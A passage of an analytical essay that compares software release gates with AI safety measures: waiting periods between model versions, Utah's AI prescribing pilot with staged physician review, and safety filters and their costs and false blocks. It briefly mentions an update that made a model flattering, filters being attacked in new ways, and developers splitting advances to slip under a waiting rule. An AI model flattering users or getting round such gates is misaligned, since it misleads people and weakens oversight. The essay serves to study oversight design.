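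Several critics think the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock note that four months is well short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer, and thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years and an agreement with China. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

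Objections also come from the other side. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. A law would remove that disadvantage within the United States but not against developers abroad. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a full pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

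Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that this let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued. If that is right, Anthropic gained six weeks of security work and lost little research progress. But the 18,000 figure doesn't measure how many break-ins the fixes prevented.

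### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a trial that combines a gate with gradually looser supervision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments, choosing only from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and later they check a weekly sample. The trial is one of three AI pilots Utah added, along with pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

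Utah's pilot widens what the system may do without a person's approval, whereas a staged software release widens the group of users. The short list of treatments is a fixed rule that a machine can enforce. The physician makes the judgments that can't be reduced to such a rule, such as whether the spots are acne.

Reviewing everything indefinitely would be expensive. If a review takes three minutes and a physician's time costs $120 an hour, each review costs $6, which is more than a month of Nolla's service at its starting price of $4.99. The first 500 reviews would take 25 hours and cost $3,000, which a company can easily afford once.

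The thresholds protect well against common mistakes but not against rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in 100 patients, they can rule out an error rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 patients the limit is about 0.6%, so the system could still seriously harm one patient in 1,000. The early patients may also have simpler skin problems than later ones. And if Nolla changes the underlying model, the first 500 cases provide much less evidence about the new one, so restarting the count would make sense.

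After the 100th patient, the physicians' review no longer stops a bad prescription from reaching a patient. For acne creams this is probably acceptable, because a patient can usually stop using one that irritates the skin. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug whose first dose can do permanent damage.

### What carries over from software

The value of early feedback seems to be the lesson that carries over best. Facebook's developers fixed faults reported during review but ignored the list that the same tool produced overnight. Moonshot measured hacking ability during training, while it could still change the data. Under the scheme annawang proposes, developers would set aside versions of a model for testing throughout training, which should reveal some problems months earlier than testing the finished model would.

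Low false-alarm rates matter even more for AI safety filters than for automated software checks. A customer usually can't override a filter that mistakenly blocks a question, the way a programmer can override a mistaken warning after looking at it, and may never learn why the question was blocked.

Where developers can make small changes, problems are easier to trace. If a company changes the model's standing instructions, its filter and the program around it on different days, it can tell which change caused a complaint. A new model is harder to divide into small changes because retraining can alter its behaviour on any subject. Fixed waits may make the problem worse. In the stock-ordering model behind DORA's early work, a higher cost per release leads to fewer, larger releases, and annawang chose not to block further training during the wait because a block would lead developers to offer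 fewer versions for testing. Developers might also try to split a big advance into steps too small to trigger the rule, so the proposal compares each version with the last model that completed its wait.

Reversal and staged release work for a model that stays on the company's own servers. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but nobody can withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October, up to 12 days before the weights were due, which gave it a chance to find faults while it could still correct them. For an open model, it makes sense to put the strictest gate just before the weights are released.

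Stable pass-or-fail rules carry over less well. A Rust compiler can reject the same memory errors for decades, but Anthropic's filters faced new kinds of attack within a year, and its researchers had to redesign the filters. The forbidden topics may stay the same while people find new ways to ask about them, so the filters need continual testing and retraining.

Precise repair is also harder in an AI model than in ordinary software. A developer can stop the online shop from showing order 1001 to the wrong customer by adding one check. But when Moonshot removed security data from two stages of training, the model still solved four fifths of the exploitation tasks, because the skill didn't depend on any single piece of data. A filter allows more precise corrections than retraining does, though changing its threshold affects every subject it covers.

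The lesson about fast recovery carries over least to AI. DORA treats a short recovery time as a sign of good performance, and for a broken payment page it is. But if a model explains how to make a weapon, restoring the old version five minutes later doesn't take the explanation back. Releasing the model to a small share of users first still helps somewhat. If ten of a million users are dangerous, a randomly chosen 1% includes at least one of them only about 10% of the time. A staged release helps much less if such people volunteer for early access, or if nobody notices what they obtained. For this kind of harm, a gate has to work before the answer leaves the system, and the savings on repair that justify many software checks don't apply.

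### Could the gates become nearly free?

Anthropic's figures are the best evidence that AI safety gates could cost almost nothing. In about a year, the estimated computing overhead fell from 24% to around 1%, and the share of legitimate traffic affected fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. A developer can also spread the cost of building a filter over billions of requests, as Google spread that of adopting Rust over many projects.

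As with automated tests, the cost of a filter also depends on what it replaces. If a company would otherwise withhold a model that could help people make weapons, or pay experts to read suspicious conversations, a filter that adds 1% to its computing bill saves money. Sharma and colleagues say one aim of their safeguards is to allow wide use of models with advanced scientific skills.

But these filters cover a narrow group of dangers that experts can describe fairly well. Suppose a developer wanted 20 such filters, for subjects from fraud to medical advice, and each wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of requests. Together they would wrongly block 1%, or 100,000 in 10 million. Many of those subjects would be harder to define than weapons, so each filter would probably make more mistakes. It isn't clear what a filter for flattery should block.

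The published overhead also excludes human labor. Anthropic's two rounds of testing took at least 4,700 hours of attacks, plus bounties and the researchers' own time, and a filter that uses less compute needs as much testing as one that uses more. Attackers will keep looking for new methods and can use AI to do it.

So filters for a few severe and well-defined dangers seem likely to become nearly free to run, though not to maintain. Removing skills from a model will probably still hurt honest users who need the same skills as attackers. Release tests may get faster as developers automate them, except where a fault takes weeks to appear. Better engineering can't remove the delay caused by Amodei's waiting period, because the period is meant to slow research down.
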